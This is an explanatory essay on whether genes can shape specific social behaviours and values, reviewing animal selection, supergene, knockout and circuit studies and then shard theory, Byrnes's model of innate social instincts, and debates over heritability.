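Breeding experiments are much easier to replicate in fruit flies. Two studies published in 2006 bred flies for aggression, with replicate lines and controls, and then tested other behaviours.

For *Molecular analysis of flies selected for aggressive behavior*, Dierick and Greenspan (2006) put 120 male and 60 female flies in a cage with 11 small patches of food. Males defended the patches, and the researchers sucked the most aggressive ones out through holes in the wall as they fought. They bred from these males to create two aggressive lines. For the two control lines, they discarded some of the fighters and bred from males picked at random from the rest, which may have selected slightly against aggression.

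After 21 generations, pairs of males from the two aggressive lines spent 33.4% and 25.9% of the observation time fighting, compared with 1.5% and 1.1% in the two control lines. But the aggressive and control lines didn't differ significantly in general activity, courtship, or how soon and how long they mated. One control line was heavier than one of the aggressive lines, but the other control line wasn't, so the difference was probably due to chance.

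When males from the two kinds of line competed for a female, the aggressive males won fewer than half of the matings, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two comparisons. This was surprising because earlier studies had found that territorial males mate more, but the test chamber had no territory to defend. Dierick and Greenspan's unpublished observations in the mixed cages suggested that mating success depended on whether the flies mated on a food patch. Selection for aggression could therefore seem to help or harm mating, depending on the test.

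The study also measured gene activity in the flies' heads. Between 474 and 775 genes differed between any two lines, and an aggressive line differed from a control line no more than the two aggressive lines differed from each other. With only one line of each kind, researchers could have attributed hundreds of chance differences to selection. At a much stricter threshold, about 80 genes differed consistently between the aggressive and control lines. With roughly 13,000 genes tested, chance would produce about 26 such differences.

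Edwards, Rollmann and colleagues (2006), in *Quantitative Genomics of Aggressive Behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, started with 60 families of wild-caught flies. They kept flies without food for 90 minutes, gave them a droplet of food to compete for, and counted each fly's aggressive acts over two minutes. They bred two lines from the most aggressive males, two from the least aggressive and two from unselected males. In each generation they scored 50 males per line and bred from 20. The heritability of aggression, estimated from the response to selection, was only about 0.10, but by generations 25 to 28 the high-aggression and low-aggression lines were 3.3 standard deviations apart.

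Edwards and colleagues found no significant differences in starvation resistance, movement, climbing, mating speed, cold tolerance, alcohol tolerance or lifespan. Female aggression did change, although they had selected only males. We would expect this if the sexes share many of the relevant variants, and it shows that the experiment could detect a strong correlated response.

Edwards and colleagues calculated that a genetic correlation of 1 between aggression and mating speed would have produced a difference of about 40 minutes in the time before mating. A correlation of 0.3 would have produced a difference of about 12 minutes, or 0.64 standard deviations, which the experiment had too little power to detect. It would also have missed a correlation of 0.19, the average for the Big Five personality traits. The results therefore rule out very large side effects of selection for aggression on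 the traits tested, but not moderate ones.

### Specific behaviour from genes with many functions

The results for gene activity looked far less specific. Edwards and colleagues found differences in 1,539 probe sets, or 8.2% of those on the chip. A probe set is a group of short DNA sequences that measures the activity of a gene. Of the 1,539, 878 had also differed between flies bred for fast and slow mating, compared with the 300 or so to 490 expected by chance. Edwards and colleagues argue that if so many genes contribute to aggression, the same genes must also affect other traits.

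They suggest that the side effects have no consistent direction, in which case they would mostly cancel when selection combines many variants. The fly data are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a gene's activity can change without that gene affecting behaviour. A single mutation can alter the activity of more than 100 other genes, so a modest number of selected variants could have produced most of the 1,539 differences.

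Genetic drift may also account for some of these changes. The analysis compared the selected groups against the variation between repeated measurements of the same line, not against the variation between replicate lines, so a large chance shift in one line could count as an effect of selection. Dierick and Greenspan's comparisons between replicates show why the variation between replicate lines matters.

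To check whether the genes influence aggression, Edwards and colleagues tested mutations in 19 of them, and 15 changed how much the flies fought. That is a high proportion, but effects on aggression seem to be common. Edwards, Zwarts and colleagues (2009) found them in 59 of 170 mutant lines in *Mutations in many genes affect aggressive behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, so few of these genes can affect only fighting.

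### Birds and the limits set by correlated behaviours

Selection for tameness in birds has also left some behaviours unchanged. Agnvall and Jensen (2016), in *Effects of Divergent Selection for Fear of Humans on Behaviour*, tested red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, after five generations of selection for low fear of people. The birds became much tamer, but selection had no effect on how they foraged and explored. Earlier studies of the same birds had found changes in growth, metabolism, reproduction and some other behaviours, so the selection wasn't precise overall.

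Great tits that explore a new environment quickly also tend to approach unfamiliar objects, take risks, and be more aggressive and dominant, according to *Endocrine mechanisms, behavioral phenotypes and plasticity*. Researchers have bred one line of fast, bold birds and another of slow, shy ones. Because they selected for both speed and boldness, the lines can't show whether selecting for speed alone would make birds bolder. The lines are more informative about risk-taking and dominance, which the researchers didn't select for.

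Behavioural ecologists call such a pattern a behavioural syndrome, meaning that differences between individuals in one behaviour correlate with differences in another. It is unrelated to the domestication syndrome. Dochtermann and Dingemanse (2013), in *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints*, estimated how much these correlations slow adaptation. They collected 35 G matrices for behaviour from 15 studies of animals including fish, birds, insects and mammals, and calculated each matrix's average autonomy across all possible directions of selection. Because sampling error alone makes traits look correlated, they compared each matrix with 1,000 random ones in which the true correlations were zero.

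The average autonomy was 0.67, so genetic correlations reduced the ability to respond to selection by about 33%. Typical genetic correlations imply reductions of 13% to 18% for body shape and for life-history traits such as growth and fertility. In the simplest case of two traits with equal genetic variance, an average autonomy of 0.67 corresponds to a genetic correlation of about 0.74. That is as strong as the correlation between the two hierarchy attitudes in the Norwegian twins, and much stronger than those between the Big Five personality traits.

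This seems to contradict the fly experiments because the studies sampled different kinds of traits. Researchers who study behavioural syndromes usually measure traits that they expect to go together, such as boldness and aggression, while the fly researchers also tested unrelated traits such as cold tolerance. The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.08, and Brommer has questioned how to interpret average autonomy. Still, it suggests that breeding for one social behaviour is likely to change similar behaviours more than the animal's other traits.

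### Shared genes or chance?

Even a real genetic correlation may not last. A correlation from pleiotropy persists for as long as the variants do, but selection can also correlate two traits when no variant affects both. If predators kill animals that are bold but not aggressive, or aggressive but not bold, the survivors will carry variants for both traits or for neither. Once that selection stops, random mating halves the association between variants on different chromosomes in each generation, so only about 3% remains after five generations.

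Dochtermann and Dingemanse recommend breeding directly against the correlation, for example by selecting animals that are very aggressive but shy. If the population responds readily, past selection probably created the correlation, whereas pleiotropy or very close linkage is more likely if it barely responds. The existing evidence is mixed. In sticklebacks, behaviours are more strongly correlated in populations that live with predators, which suggests that selection maintains the correlation, although the environment might also change how the same genes affect behaviour. Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann (2020), in *Behavioural syndromes shape evolutionary trajectories via conserved genetic architecture*, concluded that populations had kept a similar genetic structure and that this had shaped how their behaviour diverged, which is more consistent with pleiotropy.

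For the spillovers in the selection experiments, the likeliest explanations are:

| Change | Likeliest explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier breeding in tame foxes | Lower fear | Foxes that became fearful stopped breeding early |
| White spots in tame foxes | Unresolved | Much more common, but in a single line with older white-spotted ancestors |
| Adrenal weight in rats | Shared or neighbouring variants | Overlapping regions in the cross |
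| White spots in rats | Variants unrelated to tameness | A separate region with no detectable effect on tameness |
| Female aggression in flies | Variants shared by both sexes | Females changed although only males were selected |
| Body weight in flies | Drift | Only one control line was heavier |

Inbreeding explains little in the flies, since aggression barely declined over 28 generations in the lines that Edwards and colleagues left unselected. Its effect is harder to assess in the foxes. Crosses could show whether their white spots are inherited together with tameness, as they did for the rats. Researchers have already crossed foxes from the experiment to map behaviour, but none of the crossing studies that Lord and colleagues reviewed had tested whether the white-spotted descendants were also tamer.

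## Change one gene or one group of cells

A cross between selected lines can trace a behaviour to a region of the genome, but that region may contain hundreds of genes. To find out what makes an effect specific, researchers have to change one gene or one group of cells. Some genes might affect only one behaviour. Specificity might instead depend on where in the body a gene is active, or on the circuit it affects, meaning the cells whose activity it alters and the cells they connect to.

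### Birds that inherit a whole strategy

The ruff is a wading bird whose males each belong to one of three types for life. Independents fight for a place on a shared display ground. Satellites, which have pale plumes, display submissively beside an independent and mate when he is distracted. Faeders are small, look and behave like females, and sneak matings.

The three types differ in a stretch of about 100 genes. About 3.8 million years ago, this stretch broke out of its chromosome and rejoined it the other way round, a change called an inversion. Independents have two normal copies, while satellites and faeders have one normal copy and different versions of the inverted copy. According to *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion*, birds with two inverted copies don't survive.

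Birds inherit the genes in the inversion together as a block, known as a supergene, so its varied effects needn't come from one very pleiotropic gene. Paired chromosomes normally line up and swap matching pieces, but an inverted stretch can't line up properly with a normal one, and a swap inside it would usually leave some genes missing and others duplicated. One gene in the block might affect plumage, another aggression and another body size, and each could be quite specific. This is an extreme version of the problem of neighbouring variants in genome-wide studies.

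Natural selection may also have favoured the combination. *Inside the supergene of the bird with four sexes* (Maney, Merritt and colleagues, 2020) describes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's proposal that inversions are adaptive when they link variants that work well together. A male that looked like a female but picked fights would probably do badly. A faeder's traits may occur together because other combinations failed, even if no single gene affects them all.

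In *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs*, Loveland, Zemella and colleagues (2025) searched the block for the gene that explains the males' hormone differences. Independents have a lot of testosterone in their blood and little androstenedione, a weaker hormone, while the other two types show the reverse. The best candidate was *HSD17B2*, which encodes an enzyme that converts testosterone into androstenedione.

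The researchers measured gene activity in the brains, glands, livers and testes of 36 males, and later in the blood of nine. *HSD17B2* was more active in the hypothalamus of satellites and faeders than in independents, and the difference in blood was far larger. In laboratory tests, the faeder version of the HSD17B2 enzyme processed testosterone 3.3 times as efficiently as the independent version, and the satellite version 1.4 times as efficiently. Changing a single amino acid doubled the efficiency.

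Satellites and faeders had seven to eight times as much testosterone in their testes as independents did, although they had so little in their blood. Males need testosterone to make sperm. Loveland and colleagues suggest that the enzyme in the blood breaks the hormone down before it can act on the rest of the body. If so, satellites and faeders stay fertile without the other effects of high testosterone because of where the enzyme is active.

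However, the study compared natural types that differ across the whole block and didn't edit any bird's genes, so it supports the enzyme's link to the hormones more firmly than its link to aggression. Loveland and colleagues expect widespread side effects, because the enzyme also processes other sex hormones, including estradiol, and testosterone influences many tissues. They didn't measure how fast the ruff versions of the enzyme convert those other hormones.

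### One gene in two parts of a sparrow's brain

White-throated sparrows have an even larger supergene, with more than 1,000 genes. Birds with white-striped heads carry a copy of it, and tan-striped birds don't. White-striped birds sing more at intruders, while tan-striped males make more trips to feed their nestlings. Almost every breeding pair has one bird of each kind.

White-striped birds have higher levels of testosterone and estradiol in the breeding season, but these levels alone don't seem to explain their aggression. When researchers gave captive birds equal levels of both hormones, the difference in aggression persisted. Maney and colleagues therefore examined *ESR1*, which lies in the supergene and encodes a receptor for estradiol.

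In the nucleus taeniae, which resembles part of the mammalian amygdala, *ESR1* is much more active in white-striped birds, and birds with higher activity there sing more at intruders. In part of the preoptic area, the gene is more active in tan-striped birds, and birds with higher activity there make more feeding trips. Nestlings already show both differences, so adult behaviour can't cause them.

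The two versions of *ESR1* differ in the DNA that regulates the gene's activity. The proteins that bind to this DNA vary between brain regions, which may be why the supergene's version is more active in one region and less active in another. A single version could therefore raise aggression and reduce parental care through its effects in different brain regions.

Jennifer Merritt and other members of the team then tested one of these routes. They used short synthetic strands of genetic material to reduce *ESR1* activity in the nucleus taeniae of captive birds, gave the birds estradiol, and counted their attacks on another sparrow. Among birds given inactive strands, estradiol made the white-striped ones more aggressive but not the tan-striped ones. When *ESR1* activity was reduced, both kinds responded like tan-striped birds.

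Maney and colleagues describe this as the first causal evidence that a particular gene in a supergene contributes to a difference in behaviour. The experiment tested aggression, and the evidence linking *ESR1* to feeding nestlings is still correlational. If both links are causal, changing *ESR1* throughout the brain would alter both behaviours, while changing it in the nucleus taeniae might alter only aggression.

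At least one other gene in the block, *VIP*, may contribute. It encodes a signalling molecule and is more active in the anterior hypothalamus of white-striped birds, where its activity also predicts singing at intruders. The team hadn't manipulated *VIP* in these sparrows, but other researchers had reduced its activity in the same region in two other songbird species, and both became less aggressive. The supergene's effect on aggression may therefore be the sum of several genes' effects.

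### Parts of parental care in deer mice

Deer mice are promiscuous, and the fathers do little for their pups. Oldfield mice, a closely related species, are monogamous, and the fathers build nests, lick their pups and huddle over them about as much as the mothers do. Because the two species can interbreed, Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues were able to look for the genes behind the difference in *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice* (2017).

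They first swapped pups between the species. With two exceptions in male deer mice, the fostered animals grew up to care for their own pups as their species normally does. The researchers then crossed the species, bred the hybrids with each other, and measured six parental behaviours in 769 of the resulting mice.

They found 12 regions of the genome that affected parental care. One on chromosome 12 affected how much fathers huddled over, licked and retrieved pups, while regions on chromosomes 4 and 9 affected only nest building. The correlations between behaviours showed a similar pattern. Among males, huddling and licking had a correlation of 0.88, but nest building correlated at no more than 0.43 with any other behaviour. This is roughly what modular pleiotropy predicts. Eight of the 12 regions also had different effects in males and females, so evolution could change fathers' care partly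 independently of mothers'.

As in the human studies, a region that seems specific may have side effects too small to detect. With about 400 males, a cross like this would usually miss a region that explained 1% of the variation in licking.

The chromosome 4 region had the strongest effect, and it contained 498 genes. To narrow these down, Bendesky and colleagues measured gene activity in the hypothalamus and found 23 genes that differed in activity between the species. In hybrids, which have one copy from each species in the same cells, the two copies still differed in activity for nine of these genes, which suggests a change in the DNA close to each gene. One of the nine encodes vasopressin, a signalling molecule involved in many social behaviours, and it was 2.8 times as active in deer mice.

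Infusing vasopressin into the brains of oldfield mouse parents reduced their nest building but changed none of the other parental behaviours the researchers measured. Oxytocin, a very similar molecule, had no measurable effect on nest building. In house mice, silencing vasopressin neurons in one part of the hypothalamus increased nest building, and activating them reduced it.

In these mice, a change in the signalling molecule itself seems to have had a narrow effect on parenting. This complicates the common view that behaviour evolves mainly through changes in receptors. Many biologists expect this because changing where a receptor is made affects only those cells, whereas changing a signalling molecule can affect every cell that responds to it. But the researchers gave the mice a dose of vasopressin as adults, which isn't the same as giving them the other species' variant from conception.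 Other genes in the region may also contribute.

### A hormone from a new type of cell

Oldfield mice also differ from deer mice outside the brain. In 2024, Natalie Niepoth and colleagues, including Bendesky, reported that the oldfield mouse's adrenal glands contain a type of cell that researchers had not seen in any other animal. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Some Mice May Owe Their Monogamy to a Newly Evolved Type of Cell* (2024), these glands are about six times as heavy as the deer mouse's relative to body weight, and the new cell type evolved within the past 20,000 years.

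These cells produce an enzyme that helps make 20α-OHP, a hormone that biologists had long considered inactive. Niepoth and colleagues gave mice of both species a single dose and tested them 20 hours later. The hormone increased parental care in both. Among the deer mice, 17% of the treated animals groomed their pups and brought them back to the nest, while none of the untreated ones did.

The study also measured two traits outside parenting. Science Media Centre Spain's *New cell type promotes parental care in mice* (2024) reports that the hormone didn't change the animals' preference for a partner over another adult, or how much they sought shelter in a maze that tests anxiety. In a comment published there, the neuroanatomist Fernando Martínez García found it hard to understand why a hormone that promotes parental care wouldn't also strengthen pair bonds, since the two behaviours are closely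 linked in mammals.

But selection could have favoured both through different genes, for example if fathers' care is beneficial mainly when pairs stay together. The hormone affects more behaviours than vasopressin does, since it increased nest building, licking and retrieving, but it still doesn't seem to affect pair bonding.

But a single dose can't show what a lifetime of exposure would do. The new cells also have 194 genes that are far more active than in other adrenal cells, so the cells may have effects that an injection of one hormone doesn't reproduce.

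### Separate connections from one group of neurons

Earlier studies, mainly of female rats, linked certain brain areas to parenting. The review *Parenting* notes that every one of these areas is also critical for other behaviours, so destroying or drugging a whole area will tend to affect those other behaviours too. Researchers can now target much smaller groups of cells, and even one group's connections to a single part of the brain.

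Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, studied neurons in the medial preoptic area of the mouse hypothalamus that make the signalling molecule galanin. Several parts of parental care depend on these neurons. They connect to about 20 other areas, and mostly different cells supply each connection. The researchers made the neurons sensitive to light and then shone light on the ends of one connection at a time, with these results:

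| Area the stimulated connection reaches | Behaviour towards pups | Climbing a barrier to reach pups | Behaviour towards adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey | More grooming, and fewer attacks by virgin males | No change | No change |
| Ventral tegmental area | No change | More often | No change |
| Medial amygdala | Little change | No change | Less fighting between males, and less interest in male intruders among females |

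Blocking the connections in virgin female mice supported the first two results. The mice groomed pups less when the connection to the periaqueductal grey was blocked, and they crossed the barrier less often when the connection to the ventral tegmental area was blocked.

Kohl and colleagues could therefore change the effort a mouse makes to reach pups without changing what it does once it reaches them. But artificial stimulation may exaggerate what a connection normally does. When the researchers recorded the neurons that connect to the ventral tegmental area, they found no significant change in activity during parenting, and only a weak response in four of 12 mice as they entered the nest.

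A gene variant can't usually target a single connection. A variant that altered all the galanin neurons would probably change grooming, effort and reactions to adults together, unless the cells behind each connection also differ in which genes are active. Some connections also have broad effects. Scientific American describes another connection, to the paraventricular nucleus, that influences the release of several hormones, including oxytocin and vasopressin.

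Even within one type of cell, the effect can depend on the animal's hormones. Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, studied a group of preoptic neurons involved in parenting in both sexes. They found that androgens (hormones such as testosterone) changed the properties of these neurons in a way that promoted aggression towards pups, so the same cells can contribute to care or to attack.

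### Prairie voles without an oxytocin receptor

Experiments on single genes can also mislead researchers about what a gene does. Prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, are the best-known example. Researchers usually test a vole's pair bond by recording whether it chooses to stay near its partner or a stranger. This measures only part of the bond, which also includes aggression towards strangers, preferential mating and distress on separation, according to *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding*.

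Drug studies seemed to show that oxytocin was essential. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a review of research on the species, describes experiments in which infusing oxytocin into females' brains made them prefer their partner, and adding an oxytocin blocker prevented this. In males, blocking one type of vasopressin receptor before mating prevented both partner preference and aggression towards strangers.

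The species comparison suggested that specificity came from where the receptors are. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in reward-related circuits than montane voles, which don't pair up. The montane voles' receptors are concentrated in areas that control innate sexual behaviour. Oxytocin released during mating might therefore make a partner rewarding to prairie voles but not to montane voles.

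In 2023, Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported a much more direct test. They used the gene-editing method CRISPR to breed prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptor. After a week with a mate, these voles still preferred their partner. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, a review by researchers who took part in the work, calls the finding surprising and concludes that voles can form pair bonds without the receptor.

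Both kinds of experiment may be right. Voles that never had the receptor might have developed another way of forming the bond, while a drug suddenly removes the signal from an adult brain that relies on it. The drugs may well also have acted on receptors other than their intended target, because oxytocin and vasopressin are so similar. Or oxytocin may speed up bonding without being necessary for it, in which case a week together could hide the difference.

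Changing the gene's activity only in adults would test the first explanation. *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain* describes a tool that can raise or lower a gene's activity without cutting the DNA. If lowering receptor activity in adults prevented pair bonds but deleting the gene from conception did not, compensation during development would be the most likely reason for the difference.

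The same possibility affects how to read the other experiments. The sparrows, the oldfield parents and Kohl's mice all grew up with normal genes and cells before researchers briefly changed something in them. An inherited variant acts throughout development. The brain may compensate for some of its effects, but it may also build on them, so a lasting change could have side effects that a brief one doesn't.

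### Williams syndrome and raised sociability

The clearest human example of a genetic change that raises sociability is Williams syndrome, which affects about one person in 7,500. According to *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*, people with the syndrome lack one copy of 25 to 27 neighbouring genes on chromosome 7. They are strikingly willing to approach others, but most also have an intellectual disability, and their risk of anxiety is higher. *Altered White Matter and microRNA Expression in a Murine Model* also lists heart and metabolic problems, and notes that people with the syndrome have little social anxiety despite many other fears.

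As with the birds' supergenes, a change to many genes at once doesn't show that any one of them is pleiotropic. Experiments on mice can separate the genes' effects. Martin, Iceberg and Allaf (2017), in *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i*, found that mice with one copy of the gene *Gtf2i* instead of two were unusually social. A neighbouring gene, *Gtf2ird1*, seems to matter for other traits. Nygaard, Maloney and colleagues (2023), in *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model*, used it to restore performance on some sensory and motor tasks in mice that model the syndrome, but the mice's enhanced social behaviour didn't change.

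Some of the syndrome's spillover therefore comes from separate genes, but *Gtf2i* also has broad effects of its own. It encodes a transcription factor that is active throughout the body. *Deletion of Gtf2i via Systemic Administration of AAV-PHP.eB Virus Increases Social Behavior* reports that mouse embryos with no working copy die, and that mice with only one have small heads, slow growth, and skull and face defects.

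Martin and colleagues also tested mice with an extra copy of the gene and found no evidence that they were less social than normal, so sociability doesn't seem to change steadily with the number of copies. Similarly, a training signal that changes a trait in one direction may have no effect, or a different one, when reversed.

A genetic change limited to certain cells can still have side effects. *Gtf2i-encoded transcription factor Tfii-i regulates myelination via Sox10 and Mbp regulatory elements* describes mice in which researchers deleted *Gtf2i* only in the excitatory neurons of the forebrain. The mice were more sociable, but they also had motor problems and defects in myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. Other cells make myelin in the brain, so the effects of the deletion must have spread beyond the neurons that lacked the gene. Limiting a change to certain cells can spare organs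 it doesn't reach, but it doesn't protect the other functions of the altered cells or of the cells that depend on them.

### Cues, hormones and acts

Most of these experiments changed an act, such as singing at an intruder or building a nest, or a hormone that affects several acts. These acts often depend on the animal's state. For instance, the chromosome 4 region in the mouse cross had no detectable effect on nest building when Bendesky and colleagues tested the same animals before they mated.

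Stimulating a circuit can produce a behaviour even when the animal has no reason for it. *From Reductionism Toward Integration* describes experiments on a part of the hypothalamus that controls aggression. Activating it made animals attack whatever was in front of them, including inanimate objects, without any of the usual reasons for fighting, such as defending a territory.

Of these animal experiments, Kohl's stimulation of the connection to the ventral tegmental area came closest to changing a value. It made mice work harder to reach pups, and a lasting change of that kind would count as a social motivation. But virgin male mice often kill pups, and the stimulated males climbed the barrier and still attacked the pups on the other side. The stimulation increased the drive to reach a pup, which a mouse can recognise by smell and sound, but not concern for the pup's welfare.

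People with Williams syndrome show a similar gap. Many are socially isolated even though they are very willing to approach others. Making friends also takes social understanding and some caution, and the deletion doesn't improve either. Most are also highly empathic, and empathy is closer to a value than willingness to approach is. But the mouse experiments measured social behaviour such as approach, so they can't show whether *GTF2I* contributes to that empathy.

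None of these studies tested an abstract value such as honesty or fairness, and most of the animals involved probably couldn't hold one. They don't show whether a genetic change could shift such a value in people. If it can, it most likely does so indirectly, through what a person learns from innate circuits that respond to simpler things, such as a face, a touch or a cry.

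## How a genome could shape a learned value

Turner's 2022 essay argues that genes have no direct route to an abstract value. It starts from a problem in AI. If developers want a system to value trees, the system will probably learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows which parts of the network will represent it or how. So nobody can write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the system thinks there are. Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle in the brain:

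1. People acquire abstract concepts such as death by learning.
2. The neurons that come to represent a concept differ from person to person, so it has no fixed address.
3. An innate fear of death would need a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death and stays silent otherwise.
4. Genes can't specify that circuit, because they can't specify where it should connect.

The same goes for thoughts about gaining power, cheating on a partner or meeting someone of higher status. Signals from the senses are different, because the cells that carry them sit in predictable places. Genes could build a crude detector of cute faces, connect it to the output of the retina and have it trigger reward. Turner concludes that genes influence most values only through fairly simple mechanisms like this, along with the brain's general layout and the settings of its learning processes.

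Concepts might still form in predictable places relative to one another. If every brain learned to detect edges in one area, shapes in the next and people in a third, genes could wire a circuit to the third. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone. This is good evidence against a fixed location but weaker evidence against other ways of finding a concept.

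Turner first put the chance that genes reach such concepts at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and lowered it to 3% in August 2022. The last change was partly due to the history of research on pecking in chicks. Konrad Lorenz had treated pecking as innate, but in the 1950s his critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to research by Kuo that traced it to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. The example shows how easily a behaviour can look innate, but it doesn't show that genes can't reach a concept.

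### From a taste of juice to a value

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how values form without such wiring. It assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out roughly random at the local level, that the brain learns to predict its sensory input, and that innate circuits reward simple outcomes such as a sweet taste.

When a small child drinks juice, the sugar triggers reward, which strengthens whatever brain activity came just before, such as reaching for the pouch. At first this produces little more than a habit. As the child learns more about the world, reward also strengthens the thoughts that led to juice, such as remembering that there is some in the fridge. Eventually a mention of shopping can prompt the child to plan how to get juice. Turner and Pope call each of these learned influences a shard, and they describe a decision as the outcome of shards bidding for and against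 plans. They think most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat does.

Some values can develop without a dedicated reward. For example, dying would prevent nearly everything else a person cares about, so anyone who understands death has a reason to avoid it. One defender of this argument compares the aversion to death to the horror almost anyone would feel if their arm were turned into a balloon animal, even though evolution never prepared people for that.

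A value such as concern for other people's feelings is harder to explain, because no sense organ detects those feelings directly. For shard theory to explain it, some innate signal must reliably accompany those feelings, and the juice example does little to show what that signal could be.

### Innate cues as teachers

Turner credits Steven Byrnes's picture of the brain as a major influence on shard theory. Byrnes gives a more detailed answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of a proposal from 2024. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum and starts out random, and a steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, with circuits specified by genes.

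The two are hard to connect. Suppose Jun tells someone that Xiu finds them attractive. The news might be thrilling, while the same news about Fang might be unwelcome, although the messages sound nearly the same. The steering subsystem has to react differently to each message without any innate information about Xiu or Fang.

According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the solution begins with crude detectors. A circuit in the brainstem might respond to the shape and scuttling movement of a spider. It would sometimes react to a centipede and miss a spider that kept still. When it fires, it triggers alarm and pulls the person's attention towards the spider. Meanwhile, small groups of neurons, mainly in the striatum and amygdala, learn to predict the alarm from whatever the cortex is representing at that moment. Byrnes calls them short-term predictors. They work like a supervised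 learning system:

error = innate signal − prediction

Each error changes the predictor's connections so that the next error is smaller. Because the spider has taken over the person's attention, the predictor links alarm to the concept of a spider and not to the daydream about Taylor Swift that the spider interrupted. Later, the prediction alone can set off the alarm, for example when the person hears that a spider is behind them.

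This avoids Turner's obstacle because genes don't need to specify where the concept is. They specify a detector, a reaction and a place where learning can link the reaction to any concept that predicts it.

The timing of learning matters too. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a 2025 post by Byrnes, describes a predictor of other people's presence that learns only while innate detectors respond to an actual face, voice or touch. At other times it still responds to thoughts about people. A person can therefore feel compassion for strangers they have never seen, because the predictor doesn't gradually learn from the strangers' absence to ignore thoughts of them.

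### The wish to be liked

Byrnes builds the wish to be liked from the same parts. Suppose a woman called Zoe turns to a colleague and makes eye contact. In the colleague's brain:

1. Innate detectors respond to her face and gaze and signal the presence of another person.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns attention away from the colleague's own bodily feelings.
3. The cortex is still representing Zoe, so it activates the feeling she seems to have, such as pleasure.
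4. A predictor that learned from the colleague's own pleasure responds to that feeling.
5. Because the signal for another person is on, the steering subsystem treats the pleasure as Zoe's and produces reward.

In simplified form, Byrnes's circuit computes:

reward = arousal × friendliness × perceived pleasure

Perceived pleasure is negative if Zoe seems unhappy. Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, so an enemy's misery is rewarding. Arousal reflects how much seems to be at stake in the encounter.

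The account so far explains compassion and spite. The wish to be liked follows because the circuit responds most strongly to events such as eye contact or a greeting, when the other person is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The colleague is therefore rewarded mostly for Zoe's pleasure at seeing them, and learns to want that in particular. Arousal explains why some people's approval matters more. Byrnes's nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

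Byrnes thinks that compassion and the wish to be liked vary somewhat independently, even if one circuit produces both. The proposed reason is that people differ in what sets the circuit off. Someone who barely reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. Someone who reacts to every distant voice but avoids eye contact because it is overwhelming will learn more compassion than desire for approval. Byrnes suggests that this may apply to many autistic people.

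*Social status part 2/2* proposes that dominance comes from an innate drive to feel feared, separate from the drive to feel liked, and that each drive is much stronger in some people than in others. The circuit for the drive to feel feared would resemble the one for compassion, but it would respond to signs of fear or submission in another person.

Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors but calls the specific social circuits speculative and at best oversimplified. The mouse experiments on parenting circuits support the general idea that the hypothalamus contains innate circuits for social behaviour, but they don't test whether a predictor trained on an animal's own feelings also responds to the feelings of others. Byrnes guesses that the signal for another person's presence comes from the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where the galanin neurons in those experiments also lie,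 and suggests looking for the signal by tracing the outputs of an innate face detector.

### Heritable without being hard-coded

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller published a critique of shard theory, which he considers a version of the blank slate, the view that people learn nearly all their values from their surroundings. Twin studies find genetic influences on moral, religious and political values, and Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40%. Genetic influence also tends to grow with age. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller argues that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else, heritability should fall as people get older.

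Byrnes replied that reward learning can produce this rise. If Alice's innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but she never hears any as a child, her politics will start to reflect her genes only when she comes across those ideas as an adult. Innate rewards can also change with age, as sexual ones do at puberty.

The larger disagreement is about what heritability implies. Turkheimer (2024), in *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable?*, rejects the idea that heritable behaviour is programmed into the genes. Divorce is heritable, but it depends on laws and customs that no gene encodes. Byrnes points out in *Heritability* that some people divorce because they have affairs and others because depression strains the marriage, and genes can influence both.

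Turner gives the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable although our ancestors can't have faced much selection for it. Genes might change how quickly certain brain areas learn, or how neurons in those areas connect before learning starts, and people later happen to use those areas for mathematics. A learned value could become heritable in the same way, or through genetic differences in the strength of a reward or the sensitivity of a sense. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes holds both that genes predict much of personality and that people learn their goals from scratch.

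Miller also thinks Turner's argument would wrongly imply that genes can't build hearts. Genes don't have to locate a finished heart to build one, because natural selection keeps whichever variants build better hearts. On Miller's view, selection could favour variants that produce a fear of death in the same way. Turner accepts that selection can favour people who avoid death, but disagrees about what those variants change in a developing brain. Genes can set up a blink reflex before birth because the reflex needs no learned concept. Nobody can want banknotes until they have learned what money is, so genes can influence that desire only through learning.

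The claim that the cortex starts out random concerns local connections. Genes can still determine which areas connect to which, much as an engineer decides how the layers of a neural network connect before training sets the individual weights. Miller cites brain scans showing that genes influence connections throughout the cortex, but this is weaker evidence against the claim than it might seem.

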